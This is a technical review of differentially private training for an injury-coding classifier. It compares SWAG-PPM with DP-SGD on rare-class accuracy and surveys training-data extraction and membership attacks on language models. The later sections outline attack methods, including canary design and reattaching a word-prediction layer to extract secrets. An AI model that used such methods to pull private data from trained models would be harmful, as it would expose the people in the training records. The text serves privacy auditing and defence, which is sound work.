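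Other samplers don't need to converge to be private. *Differentially Private Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Heikkilä, Jälkö and colleagues, 2019) calculates the privacy loss of each decision to accept or reject a proposed move. The guarantee therefore holds wherever the chain stops, and in principle it works for any model. But the privacy loss adds up over the steps, as in DP-SGD, so the chain may use up its privacy budget before it reaches the posterior. Perfect sampling modifies the chain to produce exact draws, but Jewson and colleagues note that its results can be unstable.

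Bertazzi and colleagues proved that if a sampler meets a privacy guarantee that the posterior violates, its output distribution must differ from the posterior by at least a certain amount on some datasets. Accurate private sampling therefore still requires censoring or a β-divergence loss. Neither would be enough to give SWAG-PPM a strict guarantee, because there is no known limit on the distance between SWAG's Gaussian and the posterior.

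### Langevin dynamics and its link to DP-SGD

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is the sampler closest to ordinary network training. Each step follows the gradient on a random batch of B records and adds Gaussian noise:

θ_new = θ + (η/2) · [∇ log p(θ) + (n/B) · Σ ∇ log p(Dᵢ | θ)] + √η · z

Here η is the step size, the sum runs over the batch, and z is a list of independent standard Gaussian numbers. With small enough steps and enough time, the parameters behave approximately like draws from the posterior. The update resembles DP-SGD without clipping, but this does not by itself guarantee privacy at every stage.

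Heller and Fetaya proved that an SGLD sample need not be private even when an exact posterior draw is. They constructed a one-parameter regression with about 18 million records, in which an exact draw has an ε of 0.5 at a δ of 0.001, but the SGLD sample has an ε above 38 after 48 passes through the data. When a chain starts far from the answer, one record can noticeably change how far the chain has moved by a given step, even if it hardly affects where the chain ends up. The example is artificial, but they proved that the gap between the two ε values can be arbitrarily large. A private posterior therefore does not guarantee privacy if an agency stops the sampler early.

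Clipping each record's gradient restores the guarantee, because the accounting for DP-SGD then applies. *Differentially Private Bayesian Neural Networks on Accuracy, Privacy and Reliability* (2021) proves that every clipped SGLD run is a DP-SGD run with a penalty that comes from the prior. The reverse is true only when the noise multiplier is

σ = B / (C√(nη))

where η is now DP-SGD's step size. With 5,346 records, batches of 512, a clipping threshold of 1 and a step size of 0.1, σ would have to be about 22. In DP-SGD, the user can instead choose σ to meet a privacy target. The study found that the Langevin settings performed well within the DP-SGD family on handwritten digits. But Heller and Fetaya point out that clipping changes the algorithm, and it isn't clear that the clipped chain still approaches the posterior.

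If the agency publishes only the final parameters, theory based on convergence shows that the privacy loss may level off instead of growing with every step, as it does in step-by-step accounting. With a strongly convex loss function, which curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, two runs whose data differ in one record keep moving towards each other. The effect of an early step therefore fades, and new noise masks what remains.

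Earlier researchers proved this for gradient descent on the whole dataset, and *Differential Privacy Guarantees for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2022) extended the analysis to random batches. In the paper's logistic regression experiments, the method was more accurate than DP-SGD and almost as accurate as non-private training. These proofs do not apply to deep networks, whose losses are not convex.

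Bertazzi and colleagues removed part of that restriction. They allow the data's part of the loss to be non-convex if its total gradient never exceeds a norm of c and the prior's part is strongly convex. For a Gaussian prior with variance 1/μ and very small steps, their bound is

ε = K/4 + √(K · ln(1/δ)), where K = c²(3 + 2/μ)²

The bound does not depend on the number of steps, so the sampler can run indefinitely. But the bound is very loose. With μ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, an ε of 4 requires c to be at most 0.24, and c applies to the combined gradient of all records. If each of 5,346 records can have a gradient of norm 1, the norm of their sum can be about 22,000 times this limit. A stronger prior raises the limit only to 0.4. Bertazzi and colleagues also studied noisy SGD under similar conditions. Their bound there does not improve as the dataset grows, and they describe the effect of dataset size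 as an open problem.

### Tests on larger networks

The strict methods that rely on the posterior draw have only been tested on small models. Hu and colleagues used a two-parameter distribution in their simulations and a regression with three predictors for the salary data. Jewson and colleagues tested networks with at most ten hidden units and listed scaling the sampler to large networks as future work.

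Bayesian training with clipping and noise has gone further. Jamoussi, Dridi and colleagues (2026), in *DP-IVON-GRADSQ*, trained a network with three convolutional blocks on CIFAR-10. Their method keeps a Gaussian distribution over the parameters. At each step it draws a network from that distribution, clips each record's gradient, and adds noise to the average of the clipped gradients. It then uses the noisy average to update the Gaussian's mean and spread.

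The guarantee covers the whole Gaussian, because the method builds it entirely from noisy gradients. An agency could therefore publish any number of draws at the same ε, unlike with SWAG-PPM. It could likewise fit SWAG to the snapshots of a DP-SGD run without increasing ε, since DP-SGD already protects every intermediate network.

Jamoussi and colleagues found that their method was competitive with DP-SGD in accuracy at large and moderate values of ε, and that its stated confidence matched its actual accuracy best of the methods compared. At small values of ε, its accuracy fell faster than DP-SGD's. They suspect that the privacy noise hides the information the method needs to estimate the spread of the Gaussian. Bigger batches made the method more stable, but their largest had 512 images, which is small for private training. The classes in CIFAR-10 are equal in size, so the experiment does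 not test how such a method would handle a rare injury code.

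## Which method keeps more accuracy on rare classes

Nearly all the direct evidence comes from an experiment by Chew and colleagues on public severe-injury reports, which employers filed with the U.S. Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) between January 2015 and September 2023. The researchers trained models to assign a code for the nature of the injury based on each report's narrative. Their sample had 10,692 reports under 153 codes, and they split it evenly between training and testing, so no code had more than 100 training reports. They trained every model for 30 epochs, starting from DistilRoBERTa.

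The experiment scored each code by its F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of reports given the code that belong to it, and recall is the share of reports belonging to the code that the network finds. If a code has one test report, and the network finds it but also gives the code to one other report, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. Macro F1 averages these scores equally over codes, and weighted F1 weights each code by its number of test reports.

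| Model | ε | δ | Weighted F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-private | – | – | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| SWAG-PPM | 4.35 | order of 1/√n | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| SWAG-PPM, re-weighted | 4.81 | order of 1/√n | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| DP-SGD | 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.08 | 0.03 |

On these figures, SWAG-PPM loses almost no accuracy overall, while DP-SGD is close to useless. However, the two values of ε do not mean the same thing, and the averages don't show how well each method performs on rare codes.

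### Results by size of code

Chew and colleagues also published the F1 of every code. Grouping the codes by their number of test reports and averaging within each group gives this picture:

| Test reports per code | Number of codes | Non-private | SWAG-PPM | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98–100 | 35 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| 11–88 | 46 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 6–10 | 13 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| 1–5 | 59 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

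SWAG-PPM performs about as well as the non-private network on the most common codes. Of the 35 most common, it scored higher on 15, lower on 15 and the same on five. About three quarters of its loss in macro F1 comes from the 59 codes with five or fewer test reports.

Those 59 codes make up 2.4% of the test reports. A network that failed on all of them would lose about 0.006 of weighted F1, so comparing weighted scores of 0.75 and 0.76 reveals very little about accuracy on rare injuries. The rare codes would affect the score even less in the full public file, because the cap of 200 reports per code made the classes in this sample less unequal.

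The comparison by quarters also shows that SWAG-PPM lost accuracy on the rarest codes but not on the most common ones. In the most common quarter, both networks had a macro F1 and a weighted F1 of 0.81. In the rarest quarter, where each code had one or two test reports, macro F1 fell from 0.18 without privacy to 0.08 with SWAG-PPM, and weighted F1 fell from 0.17 to 0.06. The size of the drop is uncertain because the non-private network scored above zero on only nine of these codes and SWAG-PPM on four.

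### Whether the lost records were already lost

Chew and colleagues say overall accuracy fell only slightly because the records that lost the most weight were mainly in rare codes that the network predicted badly even without privacy. The weights are consistent with this explanation, since records in the most common quarter of codes kept nearly all of their weight.

This is true on average, but not for some codes that the non-private network could predict. Of the 59 smallest codes, the non-private network scored above zero on 18. SWAG-PPM scored zero on 11 of those 18, including six on which the non-private network had an F1 of at least 0.67. Three of the six fell from a perfect score to zero. Each code had only one to three test reports, so some of this must be luck. Still, the non-private network had learned something useful about these rare injuries that the private version had not.

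The experiment can't show that the weights caused these losses. The non-private network trained for all 30 epochs with AdamW, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. SWAG-PPM used AdamW for ten epochs and plain SGD for 20, and the tested network was a random draw. Any of these differences could affect codes with very few records. Testing a draw from the first SWAG distribution, in which every record has a weight of 1, would have separated the effect of the weights from these other differences. The researchers had already fitted that distribution, so this test would have taken almost no extra work.

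Chance also affects the scores on larger codes. On one code with 32 test reports, SWAG-PPM scored 0.48 and the non-private network 0.27, a gap that is hard to attribute to privacy. The table reports a single draw from a single run. The 2026 slides by Chew and colleagues plot F1 for 30 draws, which is better practice, but they accompany a guide by Preiss and colleagues that uses the same injury data. Tests on data with other kinds of imbalance, text lengths and types of input have yet to be done.

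### How the DP-SGD baseline was trained

DP-SGD had an F1 above zero on 29 of the 153 codes, and each of those 29 had at least 83 test reports. Its best F1 was 0.68, and most of the others were below 0.2.

DP-SGD fails on more codes than an ε of 4 requires. By the simple rule for repeated records, 50 records together have an ε of 50 × 4 = 200, so a network can learn a code from 50 reports without breaking the guarantee. DP-SGD's score of zero on codes with that many reports comes from the algorithm and the way the researchers trained it.

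They took a batch size of 512, a learning rate of 0.001 and a clipping threshold of 1 from published advice on private fine-tuning of language models, and did not search for settings that suited 5,346 records under 153 codes. The research behind that advice mainly used balanced datasets, as Chew and colleagues point out.

The private network made about 313 updates, while the non-private one, which used batches of eight, made about 20,000. Private training needs larger batches, so it would not have been sensible to match the number of updates, but the two networks had very different opportunities to learn.

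When Chew and colleagues loosened DP-SGD's privacy guarantee by raising δ, weighted F1 stayed at 0.08 up to a δ of 0.01, then rose to 0.16 at 0.1 and 0.35 at 0.99. Macro F1 reached 0.13. These poor scores suggest that noise may not be the main problem.

But training still adds noise at a δ of 0.99. A rough calculation from the batch size, number of steps and ε gives a noise multiplier σ of about 2 for the original δ and about 0.8 for the loosest one. If all 82 million parameters were trained, the noise in the average gradient had a norm of about 35 times the clipping threshold in the first case and 14 times in the second, while the norm of the average clipped gradient can't exceed the threshold. Training can still work at such ratios, because noise spreads over every direction while the useful gradients may lie in a few. But the rise from 0.08 to 0.35 suggests that the noise mattered a good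 deal.

The baseline used AdamW with clipped and noisy gradients. AdamW divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. When that size is mostly noise, the random part of each step is about as large as the learning rate allows, and reducing σ hardly shrinks it until the noise stops dominating, although the useful part of the step does grow. The learning rate may therefore explain the baseline's result as much as δ does, but the experiment tried only one learning rate.

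Two runs that need little compute would settle much of this. Both would keep the 313 updates, but one would remove only the noise, while the other would remove both the noise and the clipping. If the second run also scored badly, the training schedule would be enough to explain the private baseline's failure.

### What a tuned baseline would need

In *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how much the learning rate, clipping threshold and batch size matter when fine-tuning pre-trained image and text models with clipped and noisy gradients. They searched over all three settings together and found that no single combination worked best everywhere. The learning rate often had such a large effect that it hid the effects of the other two.

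In their CIFAR-100 experiments, about 20 updates were enough for good accuracy when the other settings were suitable, so their results don't support the objection that the injury baseline's 313 updates are too few. However, the minimum varied between datasets, and CIFAR-100 has no rare classes, since each class has 500 training images.

The clipping threshold is a more likely problem. A small threshold C shrinks the gradients of hard classes the most, because those gradients are the largest. When Rehn and colleagues trained every parameter of an image model, most gradient norms were far above the usual thresholds, and the best values of C were around 40 to 75. If the injury classifier behaved the same way, a threshold of 1 would have scaled almost every gradient down to the same norm.

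The size of this effect depends on how much of the network is trained. Rehn and colleagues mostly trained only about 1% of the parameters. In that setting, they compared a tuned threshold with a method that shrinks every gradient to roughly equal length. On SUN397, a very unbalanced set of place photographs, accuracy averaged over classes at an ε of 4 was 0.639 with the tuned threshold and 0.628 with the other method. At an ε of 0.5 the gap was wider, at 0.430 and 0.403. These differences of one to three points are far too small to explain a weighted F1 of 0.08.

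Training fewer parameters may help more than adjusting the clipping threshold. Training only 1% of the parameters reduces the norm of the noise to a tenth. Rehn and colleagues note that training all the parameters privately gives, at best, about the same accuracy as training a few, and sometimes lower accuracy when ε is small. They fine-tuned DistilBERT on 18,000 newsgroup posts in 20 groups using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original network unchanged. The threshold made little difference there, although at an ε of 1 a small threshold still reduced accuracy most on the hardest groups.

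*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* used a LoRA scaling factor 16 times as large for private training as for ordinary fine-tuning, to increase the effect of the added matrices without raising the noise.

The injury sample is too small for very large batches. In *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025), a study of a language model for the SwiftKey keyboard, the best batch size was about 65,000 examples, 12 times the size of the injury training set.

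Chew and colleagues caused some of that shortage by leaving out about 75,500 of the 86,210 public reports, nearly all of them from common codes, to save computing time. Training on half of the full file would have given DP-SGD eight times as many records. As with the full BLS file, the extra records would have done little for codes with five reports, but common codes would probably have scored far above 0.12.

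A fair rematch would need at least:

- a joint search over learning rate, clipping threshold, batch size and number of epochs, with the privacy cost of the search either counted or avoided by tuning on other data;
- a version that trains only a small part of the network;
- several runs of each method, scored code by code;
- the same effort spent on tuning SWAG-PPM, which ran with default settings.

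It is hard to predict how well such a baseline would do. With a small pre-trained network at an ε of 4, Rehn and colleagues reached 0.64 on SUN397 and 0.80 on Cassava, an unbalanced set of about 6,000 photographs of plant disease. Cassava is nearly as small as the injury sample but has only five classes, or about 1,200 images per class. SUN397 has 397 classes and averages 219 images per class, while the injury training set averages 35 reports per code. These results suggest that a score of 0.08 is avoidable, but they don't show that DP-SGD could reach 0.75.

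### Other tests of private learning on unequal classes

*Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance* (Rosenblatt, Lut and colleagues, 2024) has the broadest comparison. It covers eight public two-class tables with 336 to 11,183 rows, in which the larger class was 8.6 to 130 times the size of the smaller. The researchers tested ε from 0.05 to 5 and repeated each experiment with ten random splits.

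Most standard methods for correcting class imbalance weaken privacy. Copying rare records raises ε in proportion to the number of copies, so expanding a class from five records to 100 multiplies ε by 20. SMOTE, which creates new rare records by blending pairs of real ones, is worse because one record can influence many blends. In one example with 10,000 rows and 25 columns, it raised a nominal ε of 1 to 213.

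Giving rare classes a larger weight in the loss does not raise ε under DP-SGD, because DP-SGD clips each record's gradient after the weight is applied. The table shows the average rank of this method and three others across the datasets and values of ε, where 1 is best.

| Private method | F1 | Recall | Accuracy on the worse class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced synthetic data, then ordinary decision trees | 1.45 | 2.26 | 1.45 |
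| Logistic regression | 2.62 | 2.20 | 2.89 |
| Logistic regression with class weights | 2.65 | 2.11 | 2.59 |
| Transformer trained by DP-SGD with class weights | 3.58 | 3.70 | 3.37 |

The private transformer, a neural network of the same family as the autocoder, came last on seven of the eight measures, although the same kind of network did well without privacy. In a demonstration with 1,000 artificial points, a tenth of them in the smaller class, the private transformer assigned every point to the larger class.

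This supports Chew and colleagues' claim that DP-SGD handles small, unequal datasets badly, but it has the same weakness as their own experiment. Rosenblatt and colleagues lightly tuned the non-private models but left the private ones untuned, because tuning also leaks information. They also trained the transformer from scratch, whereas the autocoder starts from a pre-trained model.

The best-performing method fits a private statistical model to the table and draws as many artificial rare records as needed. Drawing them causes no further privacy loss, because the model is already private. But the method works only for tables with few columns (at most 32 in these tests), so it can't be applied directly to injury narratives.

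Rosenblatt and colleagues also worked out a simple case that shows why privacy noise reduces accuracy so much on rare classes. A classifier estimates the mean of each of two classes with added noise and puts the boundary halfway between them. When one class is much larger than the other, its size hardly affects the error in the boundary. If the smaller class has n₁ records, the ordinary sampling error is proportional to 1/√n₁, but the error from privacy noise is proportional to 1/(n₁ε). Reducing the smaller class from 500 records to five therefore makes the sampling error ten times larger and the privacy error 100 times larger.

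*On the Performance of Differentially Private Optimization with Heavy-Tail Class Imbalance* (Tang, Zhiyanov and Lécuyer, 2025) examines the optimiser. Without privacy noise, Adam, on which AdamW is based, learns rare classes faster than plain gradient descent because it enlarges the steps of parameters with small gradients. Privacy noise adds the same amount to every parameter's estimated gradient size, which hides the differences Adam relies on. The noise variance is public, so a corrected version of Adam can subtract it from these estimates.

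The test used a linear model on 8,192 artificial records in 255 classes. Plain private gradient descent fitted every training record in the largest class and none in the classes with 128 records. In those 128-record classes, ordinary private Adam fitted 36% of the records and the corrected version fitted 47%. In the smallest classes, with eight records each, corrected Adam fitted 9.5%, about eight points more than ordinary private Adam. The baseline in the injury comparison used the uncorrected version, so repeating the comparison with corrected Adam could also change the result.

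Those percentages measure memorisation rather than useful learning. Tang and colleagues drew the inputs independently of the labels, so a model could fit the small classes only by memorising individual records, which a privacy method ought to make difficult. They also set a minimum class size of five, because smaller classes are hard to learn under a meaningful privacy guarantee.

Two theoretical papers from 2026 reach similar conclusions. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* attributes the unequal losses to clipping, imbalance and differences in the strength of each class's distinguishing features. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* shows that under DP-SGD, adding more atypical examples no longer improves test accuracy. If that holds for real networks, an agency training with DP-SGD would not improve test accuracy by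 collecting more one-off accident reports.

### How much of the gap belongs to the mechanism

The evidence is strongest for common codes, where SWAG-PPM matched the non-private network across 35 codes and about 3,500 test reports. This is expected, because common records keep nearly their full weight.

The gap of 0.67 in weighted F1 between the two private methods reflects a difference in mechanism, but also an untuned baseline, a sample that suits DP-SGD badly, and privacy guarantees of different strength. Chew and colleagues accept that the difference in guarantees may explain part of the gap. Nobody has measured how much each factor contributes. Tuned private training gives useful accuracy on other unbalanced data, so tuning could probably close much of the gap on common codes. For codes with fewer than about ten reports, the other experiments give little reason to expect much from DP-SGD,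 however well it is tuned.

SWAG-PPM scored above zero on eight of the 59 smallest codes, while DP-SGD scored above zero on none. A network can learn to assign such a code only from the few training reports that carry it, so those reports must have kept real influence on the SWAG-PPM network. That influence may explain both the better accuracy on these codes and the weaker protection of their records.

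A true privacy guarantee limits accuracy on codes with very few training reports. Suppose a code has one training report, and a network trained without it would assign the code to a matching test report once in 1,000 runs. With the report included, a strict ε of 4 and a δ of 10⁻⁴ allow at most 55 × 0.001 + 0.0001, or about 5.5%. With two training reports, the simple rule gives an ε of 8, which allows almost any accuracy. SWAG-PPM was right on three of the 23 codes with a single test report, which had one or two training reports each. That is too few to tell whether it exceeded its stated ε. Training it repeatedly with and without a code's only report would show whether it does.

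When a code has hundreds of reports, a network can learn what they have in common while depending very little on any one of them. What it learns about a rare code comes from one or two identifiable people, so both methods protect them by making the network learn less from their reports. SWAG-PPM reduces this learning selectively, while DP-SGD reduces it for every record.

An agency that needs good predictions for rare injuries would need another source of information about them. BLS could train first on the OSHA reports, which are already public, and then fine-tune privately on its own confidential survey. The network could learn the right code for a grain-dryer accident from the public reports without exposing anyone in the survey.

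## What is known about extraction under each method

How well differential privacy protects a secret depends on how easy the secret was to guess already. Suppose an attacker who has not seen the model could guess it with probability κ. If training satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, seeing the model raises that chance to at most

e^ε · κ + δ

This limit holds however the attacker queries the model, but κ has to account for everything the attacker knows from elsewhere, including clues in other records. In the earlier example of a nine-digit identity number, the garbled copy in another record could raise κ far above one in a billion. Allowing a thousand guesses instead of one also makes κ up to a thousand times as large.

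Che and colleagues proved a more general version. Let f(α) be the lowest miss rate that the guarantee permits, at a false-alarm rate of α, for an attacker testing whether a record was in the training data. The chance of extraction is at most 1 − f(κ). Under Gaussian differential privacy with distance μ, this cap equals Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + μ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

They also showed that the cap can be tight. If there are N equally likely secrets and the attacker has m guesses, a mechanism can satisfy the guarantee and reach the cap exactly by publishing a list of m candidates that contains the true secret more often than chance. Nobody trains a network this way, so a real network may leak much less. Proving a lower cap, however, requires facts about the training as well as the guarantee.

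### Caps for a nine-digit number

Suppose nothing else in the file points to the number, so κ is 10⁻⁹. The table gives the highest chance of extracting the number with one guess when the record appears once and when it appears three times.

| Guarantee | One copy | Three copies |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 4.35, δ = 0 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| ε = 4.35, δ = 1/√n with n = 5,346 | 0.014 | No limit |
| ε = 4, δ = 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.3 |
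| Gaussian guarantee matching ε = 4 at δ = 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻³ |

An ε of 4.35 alone can multiply the attacker's chance by up to 77, which still leaves it negligible. Three copies of a record triple ε to 13.05 and raise that factor to about 465,000. Any realistic δ matters far more than ε. SWAG-PPM's δ includes an unknown constant, and if it were 1, the cap on the attacker's chance would be 1.4%, nearly 200,000 times the cap from ε alone. All the SWAG-PPM figures also assume its ε is correct, although Chew and colleagues measured it on one file.

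For DP-SGD, a δ of 10⁻⁴ raises the cap for one copy to 10⁻⁴. For three copies, the usual conversion multiplies δ by (e^(3ε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1), or about 3,000, which raises the cap to 30%. That cap is misleadingly high because an ε of 4 at a δ of 10⁻⁴ is only one point on DP-SGD's privacy curve. The same training run also satisfies the definition with a smaller δ and a larger ε. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, note that Gaussian differential privacy often describes modern private training more accurately. If DP-SGD's curve is close to Gaussian, the last row of the table applies, and the caps fall to 4 in ten million for one copy and 0.2% for three.

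An ε of 4.35 gives almost no protection to details that are easy to guess. To keep the chance of extraction below 1%, even if δ is 0, the chance of guessing the secret beforehand must be no more than about 1 in 7,700. A random four-digit PIN just meets this requirement. If the secret is which of ten body parts a worker injured, an attacker could be right 99% of the time without violating the guarantee. Many sensitive facts in an injury report are similarly easy to guess.

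### Measured extraction under DP-SGD

*VaultGemma* reports the largest extraction test, which Google ran on its own privately trained language model. The developers took about a million samples from across the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and compared its next 50 tokens with the original. They looked for exact copies and for continuations that differed from the original by up to 10%, and found neither. All the non-private Gemma models in the comparison reproduced some training text.

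No hits in a million samples would put the average rate below about three in a million, with 95% confidence. But that is an average over samples from the whole dataset, and the rate for the few most exposed records could be much higher. The test also used only one kind of attack, in which the attacker already has the 50 tokens that come before the secret.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) studied repeated records in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned four models with one to two billion parameters on 75,000 ordinary examples plus 800 canaries, each containing an email address or phone number. Each canary appeared 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. The attacker asked the model to continue the text that preceded the secret. The table shows the share of secrets that the models produced, averaged over three training runs.

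| Model | Ordinary training, 10 copies | Ordinary training, 50 copies | Clipping only, 10 copies | Clipping only, 50 copies | DP-SGD at ε = 5, any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 64% | 100% | 2% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 88% | 100% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1% | 62% | 0.3% | 83% | 0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0% | 46% | 0% | 45% | 0% |

All 9,600 attempts to extract canaries from models trained with DP-SGD failed. Sampling ten random completions per canary, instead of taking the single most likely one, also recovered none. Clipping without noise delayed extraction in some models but did not prevent it, so the noise is necessary. The VaultGemma results also show that private pretraining does not protect data added later by ordinary fine-tuning.

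This comparison makes DP-SGD look more protective than it is, because these private models had learned less, and a model that has hardly learned its task will not reproduce many secrets. LLaMA's accuracy on a test of logical inference between sentences fell from 79% to 47%, and Gemma-2's fell from 87% to 74%.

A second set of runs, with settings chosen separately for each model, partly addresses this objection. With ordinary training, Gemma-3 now produced 30% of the secrets that appeared only once. With DP-SGD, it produced none at an ε of 3, 5 or 8. At an ε of 8, its inference accuracy was 73% and its F1 score for finding personal details in text was 0.92, compared with 81% and 0.99 for the ordinary model. This is the best available evidence on secrets that occur once, although the ordinary and private models were trained with different settings.

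Che and colleagues found the same pattern in Pythia-410m, a smaller model. They fine-tuned it privately with ε between 0.05 and 16 and planted up to eight copies of each canary. None of the 28 combinations produced any extraction or measurable memorisation. Without privacy, memorisation was 0.55 for eight copies but only 0.007 for one copy, so the experiment is much stronger evidence about repeated records than about unique ones.

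None of this shows directly how much a naturally rare record leaks. A theoretical result shows that atypical examples stop improving accuracy under DP-SGD, which is consistent with low extraction, but accuracy does not measure extraction. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) cautions that it is uncertain how far results for canaries apply to other training records. How well a model memorises a canary's secret depends on how the canary embeds it and when the canary appears in training. A few copies near the end can leave a stronger trace than many earlier ones.

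### Protection beyond the formal limit

Whether these results are better than the guarantee depends on the secret. A random seven-digit phone number that appears once has a κ of 10⁻⁷. At an ε of 8 and a δ of 10⁻⁵, the cap on extracting it is about 0.03%, so in theory an experiment with a few hundred canaries should find nothing.

DP-SGD protected repeated records much better than its formal guarantee promises. Models trained with it produced none of the repeated secrets, while ordinary training exposed between 46% and 100% of them. Fifty copies at an ε of 5 give a combined ε of 250, which is too large to rule out extraction.

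Membership tests also do much worse than the guarantee allows. If the guarantee at an ε of 8 is close to Gaussian, it allows an AUC of up to about 0.88, even for a single copy. Noor and colleagues measured AUCs of about 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

Mitchell and colleagues tested an even weaker guarantee. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Gemma model on the Enron emails, a public collection of company messages, with a noise multiplier of 0.004. The formal upper bound on μ was about 13,000, or about 570 if each record took part in only five steps. A μ above about 7 already permits almost perfect detection. Their strongest test found a μ somewhat above 1.35, the value that corresponds to detecting 75% of the canaries at a false-alarm rate of 25%.

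This is partly because DP-SGD's accounting also covers attackers who see every intermediate network. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) studies the more realistic case where attackers see only the final model. Random noise also disrupts memorisation, because a network has to reproduce a long secret exactly.

The experiment by Mitchell and colleagues also shows that weak tests can miss leaks. They found a concerning leak only with their own canaries, and the same model would have passed with the five older types, including random tokens and real emails. A result of zero can mean that a method protects its records or that the canaries were too hard to memorise.

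### The lack of tests on SWAG-PPM

Chew and colleagues report no membership or extraction test in their 2025 paper, and no such test of SWAG-PPM appears to have been published. In the same group's closest result, on synthetic incomes, record weights reduced the highest identification risks but raised some moderate ones.

Evidence on Bayesian networks in general is mixed. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Membership Privacy in Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, found that sampling by SGLD prevents leakage of the training data to some extent. But *Who's Afraid of Thomas Bayes?* (2021) found that its Bayesian networks were about 10% more vulnerable to membership tests than ordinary ones. They were also much more confident about records they had trained on than about new ones. Neither result shows how well SWAG-PPM protects records, because the methods differ and neither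 uses its record weights.

SWAG-PPM might do well in an extraction test because it weights the training records and draws the model's parameters at random, but most records keep nearly full weight. No experiment has measured how much training data can be extracted from a model trained this way.

An injury classifier is also harder to attack than a text generator, because it outputs only codes. The attacker would need something like the word-guessing attack of Elmahdy and colleagues. An attacker who has the model's parameters might do better by reattaching the word-prediction layer of the public DistilRoBERTa model and using the fine-tuned network to predict a missing word. Nobody has reported trying this on the autocoder.

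Audits that measure only loss can miss content that an attacker can extract, so a proper test must also attempt extraction. Noor and colleagues compared loss with extraction on the same canaries. Among canaries in the training data, loss predicted with an AUC of 0.69 whether a canary's secret could be extracted. A stronger membership score had an AUC of only 0.54 on this task, although in some of their models it had separated training canaries from unseen ones with an AUC above 0.96.

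### Planting the canaries

The public severe-injury reports suit the missing test because they would allow a direct comparison with the published accuracy figures. Each canary would be an artificial narrative with an injury code and a secret, such as a reference number chosen at random from 100,000 possibilities. At ε = 4.35 and δ = 0, one guess at the secret would then have at most a 0.08% chance of being correct.

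The secret has to be this unpredictable because an attacker may otherwise guess it without the trained model, in which case a correct guess isn't evidence that the model leaked it. Che and colleagues demonstrated this on a model trained at an ε of 4. An attacker who never saw the trained model could reproduce 32% of the secrets in canaries below the study's threshold of about nine bits of unpredictability (one chance in about 540). Such guesses failed for all 39 canaries above the threshold.

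A standard canary would appear once, under a common code, in an ordinary narrative. Other groups would change one property at a time:

- Rarity: the canary's code has about ten other training reports, or only one.
- Repetition: the same canary appears three or ten times.
- Loss: the narrative is unusual for its code, or has the wrong code.

Seven groups of 300 canaries would give 2,100 in all, which could be spread over 14 training runs of 150 each. Including repeated copies, the canaries would make up about 7% of the training data on average, close to the 6.4% in the main experiments of Mitchell and colleagues. Each run should include at most one canary per rare code, since several would make the code less rare.

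An auditor could write the narratives using the method of Mitchell and colleagues, who asked a language model for realistic emails and made its choice of words more random than usual. The resulting text is odd but still resembles real data, and writing it requires no access to confidential records. They found that very random text worked best for membership tests and moderately random text for reconstruction. Networks with few trainable parameters memorised the most random text poorly, so the experiment should cover a range of randomness levels. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) developed another strong type of canary in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, which Mitchell and colleagues recreated by repeating pairs of tokens that never occur together in the training data. Such canaries are useful for testing a guarantee but look nothing like an injury report.

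Mislabelled canaries need separate runs because, under SWAG-PPM's default rule, a single extreme loss raises the weights of the other records, and the audit results would then no longer apply to the original file. The auditor should also recompute ε with the canaries included, since they can change it.

### Methods to compare

SWAG-PPM changes several things at once, so testing it only against ordinary training would not show which of them protects the records. The experiment needs these versions:

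| Version | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training for 30 epochs | Exposure without any protection |
| Ordinary training, stopped early | Whether shorter training would protect records as well |
| One draw from SWAG, no weights | The effect of the random draw |
| Weighted training, releasing SWAG's mean | The effect of the weights |
| SWAG-PPM with its weights shuffled among records | Whether it matters which records get low weights |
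| SWAG-PPM | The effect of the full method |
| Tuned DP-SGD at ε = 4 | The accuracy and leakage of a method with a strict guarantee |
| DP-SGD with less noise | Leakage at the same accuracy as SWAG-PPM |

Matching accuracy matters because a network that has learned less usually leaks less. The auditor could choose the stopping time for ordinary training and the noise for the last version so that both reach SWAG-PPM's macro F1 of 0.44. Weighted F1 would be a poor target because rare codes hardly affect it. Tuned DP-SGD at an ε of 4 may not reach a macro F1 of 0.44, in which case the auditor should report its leakage alongside its lower score.

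The last version belongs in the comparison even though its formal ε could be in the hundreds. In 2024, Michael Aerni and two co-authors re-examined five defences that had no formal guarantee and found that earlier tests had underestimated leakage by about a factor of ten. None of the five matched well-tuned DP-SGD that kept high accuracy, even though the DP-SGD guarantee was too weak to be meaningful. SWAG-PPM has more theory behind it than those defences, but it should be compared with DP-SGD in the same way.

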